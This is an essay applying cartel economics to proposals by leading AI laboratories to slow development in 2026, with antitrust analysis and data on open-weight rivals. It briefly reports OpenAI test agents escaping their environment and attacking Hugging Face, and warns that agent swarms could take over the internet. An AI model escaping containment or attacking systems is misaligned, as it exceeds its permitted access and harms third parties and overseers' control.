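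Outsiders' initial market share was a poor guide to which cartels would collapse. Outsiders had only 3% of the folic acid market, but Chinese producers then expanded in it, as they did in the markets for vitamins B1, B6 and C. The American company Archer Daniels Midland entered the vitamin B2 market by buying a factory from a brewer's subsidiary.

The B12 cartel appears to have tolerated its outsiders. They could undercut it, and its two members could do little to stop them, but Igami and Sugaya count it among the cartels successfully raising prices by early 1991. The most likely explanation for its survival is that its outsiders didn't grow as the Chinese producers did in other vitamins, though there is little direct evidence about the B12 outsiders.

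### The shipping cartels and their challengers

From the 1870s, British shipping companies formed cartels, known as conferences, that fixed freight rates and sailing schedules on major routes. They were legal at the time. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) examined 47 attempts between 1879 and 1929 to enter three conferences, on the routes to South Africa, India and the Far East.

The conferences could not stop anyone from putting a ship on their route. The founder of a new line was typically a manager with ten years' experience at a shipping company who had borrowed money from his relatives. But he struggled to find customers because the conferences had made it expensive to switch. A merchant who used only conference ships for six months could get back about 10% of what he had paid, but only if he stayed loyal for another six to nine months. If he switched to the newcomer, he stood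 to lose about 10% of a year's freight charges.

| | Admitted to the conference | Left the route | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price war (14 entrants) | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| No price war (33 entrants) | 28 | 4 | 1 |

The conferences admitted 36 of the 47 entrants, most of them without a fight. Eight of the 14 lines less than five years old faced a price war, compared with six of the 33 older ones, and larger companies were also less likely to face one. Scott Morton infers that the conferences attacked firms they expected to run out of money first. Owners' social status seems to have mattered too. In *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, Podolny and Scott Morton (1999) found that the conferences were 40% less likely to attack entrants whose owners had high status.

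A typical price war lasted about three months and halved the freight rate. When Austrian Lloyd began sailing to Bombay in 1881, the rate fell from 20 rupees to 5, then returned to 20 once the line joined the conference. A price war with the Japanese line NYK in 1896 cut the rate to Yokohama from 480 pence to 300. NYK stayed, and the rate recovered only to 384. On the South African route, the shipowner Houston could cover his costs at half the usual rate. The conference let the rate fall from 510 pence to as low as 192, and he left.

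Scott Morton points out that rates sometimes recovered while the entrant's ships were still sailing, often just as it joined the conference, which suggests that these price wars were more than ordinary competition. Letters between conference members also show that they wanted to drive entrants out. In July 1903, members of the Bombay conference agreed to quote very low rates to the Persian Gulf to punish the Strick Line. By the end of August they were discussing whether to give Strick a monthly sailing to Bombay if it left the Gulf. With only 14 wars to study, the estimates of what provoked them are rough, but conferences evidently decided whether to fight or admit an entrant based on cost.

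### Four ways to answer an outsider

A cartel can tolerate outsiders, bring them in or buy them, fight them, or persuade a government to shut them out. Many cartels have tried more than one of these approaches.

Tolerating outsiders costs a cartel nothing at first, and it worked for the vitamin B12 cartel. But the cartel's high prices give outsiders money to expand. OPEC tolerated shale producers while oil was above $100 a barrel, and by the time it stopped, the shale industry was large and experienced enough to survive a price war.

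A cartel that admits an outsider can quickly restore the old price, as the Bombay conference did in 1881, but its members have to give up some of their business. This was easier for the shipping conferences when trade was growing, because they could give a newcomer some sailings without cutting anyone else's. In a thesis on cartel membership, Havell found that small firms in large cartels were the most likely to join and leave, and that cartels with more of this movement were less likely to break down. Buying an outsider removes it more permanently, and a price war can lower the purchase price. Scott Morton cites research by Burns suggesting that American Tobacco cut its prices so that it could pay less for its rivals.

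A price war works best against an outsider that has little money and no other business to support it. It is much less effective if the outsider's equipment will stay in use after a bankruptcy, as the shale wells did. The cartel's members also have to divide the losses among themselves, as the shipping conferences did with direct payments.

Governments have helped cartels with export tariffs on potash and anti-dumping duties on imported citric acid. Japanese export cartels, which had active state support, lasted ten years on average, the longest of any large sample in Levenstein and Suslow's survey. But state help isn't always enough. American salt producers formed the country's first known price-fixing cartel in the nineteenth century and had some support from state regulators, but each agreement collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy to start making salt. A government also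 has little power over foreign producers unless they want to sell in its market.

### What makes an outsider dangerous

Outsiders have done the most damage when they could expand quickly, when the cartel did not control their inputs, and when buyers were willing to switch. Shale producers and Chinese vitamin C makers met all three conditions. Challengers to the shipping conferences could usually find ships, but the loyalty rebate made merchants reluctant to switch, which gave the conferences time to decide whether to fight or negotiate.

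The formula for a cartel's margin implies that a few outsiders that can expand quickly may limit the cartel more than a large group that can't. Suppose customers buy 1% less when the price rises by 1%. If outsiders have 31% of the market but cannot expand, the cartel's most profitable margin is 69% of the price. If they have only 11% but raise output by 10% for every 1% increase in price, that margin is 42%.

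A cartel that neglects new technology may also lose control over what outsiders need. Levenstein and Suslow cite Baker's argument that established cartel members are less likely than newcomers to adopt innovations, so outsiders can enter with better methods as well as lower prices. In Griffin's sample, new technology was decisive in ending four cartels, in rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate. The vitamin C producers had more warning than most, since the Chinese process was several years old when they formed their cartel.

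## What restraint are the leading AI laboratories attempting, and does cartel reasoning apply to it?

In 2026 some heads of the leading AI laboratories proposed a slowdown, known as pacing. By early December the laboratories had agreed on some ways of monitoring their models, but the only pace limits in force were ones that individual companies had set for themselves.

### From a petition to a delay

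In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment. The law firm Holland & Knight says there were about 1,200 agents and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

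Later that month, employees of the leading laboratories published a petition called Pacing the Frontier, where "the frontier" means the most capable models. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the industry and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories didn't promise to slow down, and they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", the same problem the filling stations faced.

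Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to bring in authoritarian countries. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He argued that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July might be able to take over the internet.

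His rivals replied quickly. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose AI company is xAI (also called SpaceXAI), wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). None of them promised to train or release models more slowly. On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

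President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies met officials on 3 December to set deadlines, as CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will keep the models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have a committee of its board review compliance.

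Anthropic had gone further by then. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, described steps he called voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were to follow. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also no longer uses it for research on future models during its first 14 days, except for safety work.

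A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Amodei had proposed limiting how fast AI improves, so a company could comply fully with either proposal while ignoring the other.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Who undertook it | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
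| After the July attack | Pause in some training | OpenAI | Yes, temporarily |
| September | Outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No |
| 29 September | Accord on controls and audits | Six companies and the White House | No |
| 30 November | Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Yes |
| 30 November | 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic | Yes |
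| 3 December | Dates for carrying out the accord | The same six companies | No |

Anthropic's delay doesn't count as coordination, because Amodei didn't make it depend on anyone else delaying. He does hope others will follow, and describes a "race to the top" in which responsible conduct attracts recruits and customers until competitors copy it. General Electric's published price book was also a unilateral act, but it made commercial sense only if Westinghouse responded. Anthropic's delay could make sense without a response if it improves security, which is one reason to hesitate before treating it as an invitation to collude.

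### Is there a maverick among the leaders?

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the clearest dissenter. ETV Bharat reported that in mid-September he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. He therefore objected to a shared restraint on pace but was content with a unilateral one. Two weeks later Meta signed the accord, which didn't require a shared slowdown.

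Google's position is less clear. Hassabis supported Amodei's call, but Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the second essay. *Skynet With A Press Office* quotes an observer who contrasted Google's progress towards AI that improves itself with Amodei's plea for the government to stop it. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of this self-improvement.

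But these releases are weak evidence that Google is a maverick. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic also released models, Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Besides, a release completes a process that began much earlier, whereas Anthropic's delay concerns the start of one. To judge whether Google was holding back, we would need to know when it planned to start its next large training run and whether it had changed that date.

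Baker's theory also requires that a maverick's reluctance limit the others, so speed alone isn't enough. If three laboratories would accept a joint delay of up to 6, 10 and 20 weeks, they can agree on 6 weeks at most, and the first laboratory is the maverick. For Google to be the maverick, there would need to be evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI would slow down more if Google did. Amodei gave a general reason to suspect this, since he called six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, but he wasn't describing Google in particular. With only one company's delay as evidence, nobody can yet tell whose reluctance is limiting the others.

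Meta is closer to a fringe producer that carries on at its own speed if the other laboratories would slow down without it. If they wouldn't, its refusal is enough to prevent a slowdown, which makes Meta a maverick even if its models are not the best.

### How pace differs from price

Firms fixing a price can agree on a number, but the pace of AI development has no equivalent measure. Holland & Knight list the computing power used for training, the nature of the training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI as things laboratories might limit. Laboratories might also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems on its own would have to pass certain safety tests before development continued. A company that keeps to one limit can still advance in other ways. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that this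 would make up for some of the lost time.

The gain from breaking ranks may also last longer. A filling station that cuts its price loses its advantage as soon as the other station matches it. A laboratory that carries on while the others wait comes out with a better model, and if that model speeds up its research, the advantage may grow. The basic condition for restraint can show how much this matters. Suppose n laboratories share a profit π equally. One that breaks ranks takes the whole profit for a period and then has a probability w of being so far ahead that it keeps the market for good. Otherwise competition returns and it earns nothing. With a discount factor of δ, it holds back if

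π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π + wδπ / (1 − δ), which rearranges to **δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) / (1 − w)**

| Chance of a permanent lead | Lowest discount factor, 2 laboratories | Lowest discount factor, 4 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.67 | No patience is enough |
| 50% | No patience is enough | No patience is enough |

With four laboratories, a one-in-four chance of winning the whole market is worth as much as a secure quarter of it, and a laboratory that abandons restraint also gains immediately. Even very patient companies can therefore abandon restraint if they believe that one winner will take the whole industry. This calculation leaves out the danger that the laboratories want to avoid. A company has less to gain from winning a race that it expects to end in disaster for itself as well as others.

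Detection is harder too. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The writer still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because its 26 October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Ivaldi and colleagues doubted that rivals could monitor each other's research, and that doubt seems to apply fully here.

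Amodei's evaluators are meant to solve this problem, and he calls them the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Several European chemical cartels used an outsider in a similar way, having the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand collect and check sales figures so that members could trust the numbers without trusting each other. The arrangement works only if the outsider sees everything relevant, and thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Independence is another difficulty, since The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

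Nobody has announced a punishment for a laboratory that speeds up, but the obvious one is for the others to speed up too. That threat is believable because a laboratory that saw a rival pulling ahead would want to speed up anyway. Carrying it out would restart the race that everyone was trying to avoid, and people outside the agreement would bear much of the risk. Customers gain when a price cartel punishes a cheat with a price war, but punishment by racing might give them better models while making accidents more likely for everybody.

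The two kinds of restraint also differ in who bears the loss. Members of a price cartel earn more because their customers pay more. A laboratory that delays a model on its own bears much of the loss itself, and Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". If all the laboratories delayed together, none would lose its position. They might even save money, because each spends heavily on training largely to keep up with the rest. Subscribers would pay the same fee for a product that improved more slowly. A joint slowdown could therefore be profitable even if nobody raised a price, and this should worry a competition authority more than any other part of the comparison.

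### When restraint protects people outside the market

A maverick in a price cartel helps buyers, hurts its rivals, and usually affects nobody else. When the shared restraint guards against harm, third parties also have a stake. A laboratory that refuses to slow down still gives its subscribers a better model sooner, but it may also endanger people who bought nothing from it, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face. Because prices don't reflect this risk to others, competition for buyers' money can push laboratories to advance faster than would be best for everyone together. Whether such a maverick does good depends on the size of that risk, which a theory of pricing can't determine.

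Economists have studied this sort of restraint in pollution treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett applied to countries the test that d'Aspremont and colleagues had applied to cartels. Under this test, an agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Countries that sign cut their pollution more than they would alone. Those that stay out enjoy the cleaner air without making those extra cuts, much as a cartel's outsiders profit from its high price.

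A simple version of the model applies easily to five equal laboratories. Suppose each week of delay by any laboratory makes the world safer and is worth 1 to each of the five. A laboratory loses q²/2 by delaying q weeks, so each extra week is a bigger loss than the last. A laboratory acting alone delays by one week, because further delay would lose it more than it gained. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to each other, so three members delay by three weeks each.

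| Members | Weeks each member slows | Total weeks, all five laboratories | Net benefit to a member | Net benefit to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – |

An agreement of three is the largest that holds. A member that left would still get 6.5, so it has no reason to leave, and an outsider that joined would see its payoff fall from 10.5 to 9.0. All five would be better off in a full agreement, but each could then gain 4 by leaving. Barrett found more generally that an agreement can keep many members only if it achieves little more than the countries would have achieved separately. The White House accord has six corporate signatories and no limit on pace, which is consistent with that pattern, though one case can't establish it.

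The table also covers only the laboratories. If the public gains from each week of delay too, even the full agreement would slow AI down too little, because its members would consider only their own benefit. The subscribers' loss would have to be subtracted from the public's gain.

In the model, every laboratory's delay helps equally, as every tonne of pollution avoided does. That may not hold for AI. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced AI system, the benefit depends on how much the fastest laboratory slows down, and delays by the others achieve little. Suppose each week of delay by the fastest laboratory is worth 5 to every laboratory, with the same costs as before. If all five slow by five weeks, each again gets 12.5. A laboratory that slowed by only one week would cut everyone's benefit to 5 and end up with 4.5 after its own costs, so none would want to leave.

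If only the fastest laboratory's pace matters, a full agreement among equals is much easier to keep, provided each is confident that the others will slow down too. The agreement is also much more fragile, because one laboratory that sees no danger can undo the whole restraint by continuing at full speed. If the laboratories' delays add up instead, the others can still achieve something when one free-rides. Both versions leave out the commercial prize for getting ahead, which would tempt even a laboratory that took the danger seriously.

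### What antitrust law allows

American law gives such third parties less weight than one might expect. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explain, courts treat some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal regardless of their effects. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

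A pact to slow the development of better models could count as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight doubt that any safety justification would save a pact whose only purpose was to hold back development. They think a court would treat companies quite differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

Safety has already failed as a legal defence for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until their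 fees rose. The Court condemned the boycott without weighing the merits of their cause.

Authorities have also acted against agreements that restrained only technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. So rivals can collude on technical development, which Ivaldi and colleagues thought unlikely. The carmakers' restraint harmed the people who breathed the exhaust, whereas the laboratories say theirs would protect people outside the industry. A rule based only on the form of the agreement would treat the two alike.

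Some coordination carries less antitrust risk. Companies can let evaluators in without agreeing on anything with a competitor. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats joint research more leniently, though Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. To allow discussions of pace, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

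Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies questioned whether the requested waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In early December there was still no public sign of an exemption. By then Amodei was concentrating on legislation that would bind every frontier developer and so leave competitors with less to agree among themselves.

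### The lawsuit and the federal inquiry

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Buist v. Anthropic* is a proposed class action for Americans who have bought individual subscriptions since 12 September, the date of Amodei's first essay. Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want damages and an order against joint limits on the speed of development, computing power or release dates. They accept that any company may decide on its own to slow down.

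The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They argue that competitors have no right to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

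Public statements can carry an invitation to collude, as U-Haul's earnings call did. But the plaintiffs still need to show an agreement about pace, and the replies are vague on that point, since "Dario is right" doesn't set a schedule. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may matter more, depending on whether the companies were discussing safety tests or speed. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received less than they would have under competition. Anthropic's delay is awkward evidence of this because the plaintiffs say they don't object to independent decisions of that kind.

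The dispute so far has been over procedure. SpaceXAI tried to split its part of the case from the rest and take it to arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. The judge refused the split, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November. The ruling does not settle whether the companies made an agreement.

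The Federal Trade Commission also enforces competition law, but its inquiry concerns consumer protection law. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before Amodei's first essay and also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the July attack. In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards to look for violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC was therefore examining whether the laboratories had been careful enough while private plaintiffs were suing them over a plan to be more careful together.

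### A safety measure or a cartel?

As early as October 2025, David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Reed Albergotti disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), judging that Anthropic's leaders were sincere and that the two sides differed over what the technology was likely to become. After Amodei's first essay, Sacks told the laboratories to stop claiming that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

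The suspicion has a respectable economic basis. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that a company that accepts a costly rule can gain if the state imposes it on everyone and rivals find it more expensive to follow. Outside audits are a plausible example because they cost small companies proportionally more. The columnist cites Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", in which bootleggers profited from a ban on alcohol that Baptists believed in, and suggests that Amodei is both.

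Anthropic's flotation on Nasdaq adds to the doubt. Its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. An index provider added the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

Some of the evidence favours the other reading. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If so, it accepted that loss long before it could expect rivals or the law to follow. The July attack was real, and employees of competing laboratories signed the petition together. Townhall had complained that the first essay ignored product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. In the second essay, Amodei wrote that new rules should not weaken liability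 and that complying with them should not protect a company from it. Even the plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer has warned that AI "could kill us all".

Motives probably matter less than either side suggests, because even a sincere agreement could protect the largest laboratories from competition, and one made for profit could still reduce the danger. The terms are more informative. So far, the companies have jointly accepted audits and controls, and Anthropic has accepted a modest delay that no outsider can fully verify. Neither amounts to a cartel, but a common limit on training would come much closer, especially if the companies that drafted it could also decide who else had to obey it.

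Chinese state media made that last objection from outside. The Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The objection has some basis, since Amodei's essay presented pacing as compatible with keeping the United States ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily compared the plan to a club whose founders had written the membership rules before announcing the guest list. A developer that expects the rules to keep it behind has little reason to join, whatever it thinks of the danger.

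## How much pressure do open-weight and low-cost developers put on the leaders?

Outsiders can limit the prices that a group of leading firms charges only if buyers accept the outsiders' products as substitutes. The leading AI laboratories now compete with many developers whose models are somewhat worse, much cheaper and often free to download.

### Who gives models away, and why

Most of the best open-weight models come from China. DeepSeek began as an offshoot of a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, grew out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, another start-up, makes Kimi. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company, makes Qwen, and the phone maker Xiaomi makes MiMo. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Elsewhere, the French company Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia and,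 more recently, Amazon also publish weights. Meta popularised the practice with Llama in 2023, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark model of April 2026 as closed.

A company that gives away a model has to earn money from something else. Alibaba and Nvidia sell the computing that models need, so cheap models can bring them more business. Suppose customers buy 100 − p tasks at a price of p each, and every task needs computing that costs 30, of which 10 is a cloud company's profit. A laboratory with the only good model would charge 65 and sell 35 tasks, making a profit of 1,225, while the cloud company would make 350. If a free model of the same quality appeared, the price would fall to 30 and customers would buy 70 tasks. The laboratory's profit would disappear, and the cloud company's would double to 700.

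In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a public letter supporting open-weight models. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* suggests that the signatories probably expect these models to increase demand for their own products. A phone maker such as Xiaomi could similarly gain if cheap models make its devices more useful.

Start-ups without a cloud business have other reasons to release their weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity, but it still planned to publish the weights within days. Other companies can then run the model on chips they have already paid for, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in a quote in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Moonshot gains users it could not have served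 and can still sell its own subscriptions. DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the machines of Chinese public bodies, which want to keep their data to themselves. Governments elsewhere may be customers too, because a country that wants its own AI can build on an open model for less than it would cost to start from nothing. That demand could suit a European developer such as Mistral.

The Chinese government encourages open release, but mostly indirectly. Meinhardt and colleagues mention its long investment in engineering education and its support for computing infrastructure. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state help. Meinhardt and colleagues also warn that the government could quickly restrict open models after a serious accident, and that nobody yet knows how profitable open-model developers will be.

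The developers' incentives can also change. On 16 November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, although Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as closed too. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports that Alibaba has promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models. A company with a strong enough model may prefer to sell access to it and use free versions to attract customers.

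### How far behind they are

Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag therefore depends on when it is measured, since it grows steadily between releases and drops when a strong new open-weight model comes out.

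Other tests give longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models only on hacking. AISI gave each model up to five attempts at 70 short tasks and also had it attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, but in the 32-step attack it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. The table adds findings from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, including a test of whether models can tell from photographs how much of a piece of IKEA furniture someone has assembled.

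| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, January–May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
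| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | About 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the outsiders had gained ground. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in general ability has risen from three months to four. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, written in late November, suggests that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind as they lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models, though several similar forecasts about Chinese developers have not come true.

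These figures probably understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, an average lag of four months would be nearer eight. Part of the difference may come from hosting, because the people who run private tests often use outside hosts, some of which run the models badly. The lag is also counted from the day a closed model goes on sale, so public comparisons could not detect Anthropic's full lead over the outsiders while it was holding back its Mythos model.

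### What they charge

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short fragment of text. In August 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.00, according to *The AI 'death zone' is here*, an investor's commentary (Minevich, 2026). But a price per token can mislead, because one model may need far more tokens than another to do the same job.

AISI therefore also compared what it cost to finish a task:

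| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

The savings range from about 60% to 98%, so "low-cost" covers a wide range of discounts. AISI counted only tasks that both models solved every time. This makes the comparison fair but excludes harder tasks, for which a buyer might pay more for a better model. The closed models in the table were also several months older than the open ones, so they were not the best the leaders were selling.

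### What a usage ranking shows

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, and journalists often use its weekly ranking as a measure of who is winning. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's customers used 252 trillion tokens in the week of 23–29 November 2026, about twice the 127 trillion that Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives for a week in mid-September. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for 100 trillion of the November total. The Chinese models in the ranking totalled 166 trillion, almost twelve times the American models' 14 trillion.

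That ratio covers only the nine most popular models. Another 72 trillion tokens went to models further down the list. If all of those models had been American, the Chinese models would still lead, but by less than two to one. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how many models are counted.

OpenRouter also handles only a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are developers who want to be able to switch between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. Its ranking leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who use a chatbot through its own app. ChatGPT alone has more than 760 million weekly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The ranking also leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model privately, which makes the outsiders look smaller than they are. Download counts don't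 correct for this, because one person may download a model and never use it while another serves thousands of customers with a single copy.

Token counts also don't measure spending. Minevich reports that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, which implies that its customers paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else's. An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave 5% to OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). At that split, the two leaders would still collect 72% of the money if they could charge 50 times as much per query as open models did.

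The ranking is better evidence that buyers are willing to switch. By mid-July, according to Minevich, Chinese models handled 58% of the tokens that American firms bought on OpenRouter. Those firms could have chosen American models there, but many apparently decided they didn't need one for routine work.

### How quickly the outsiders can supply more

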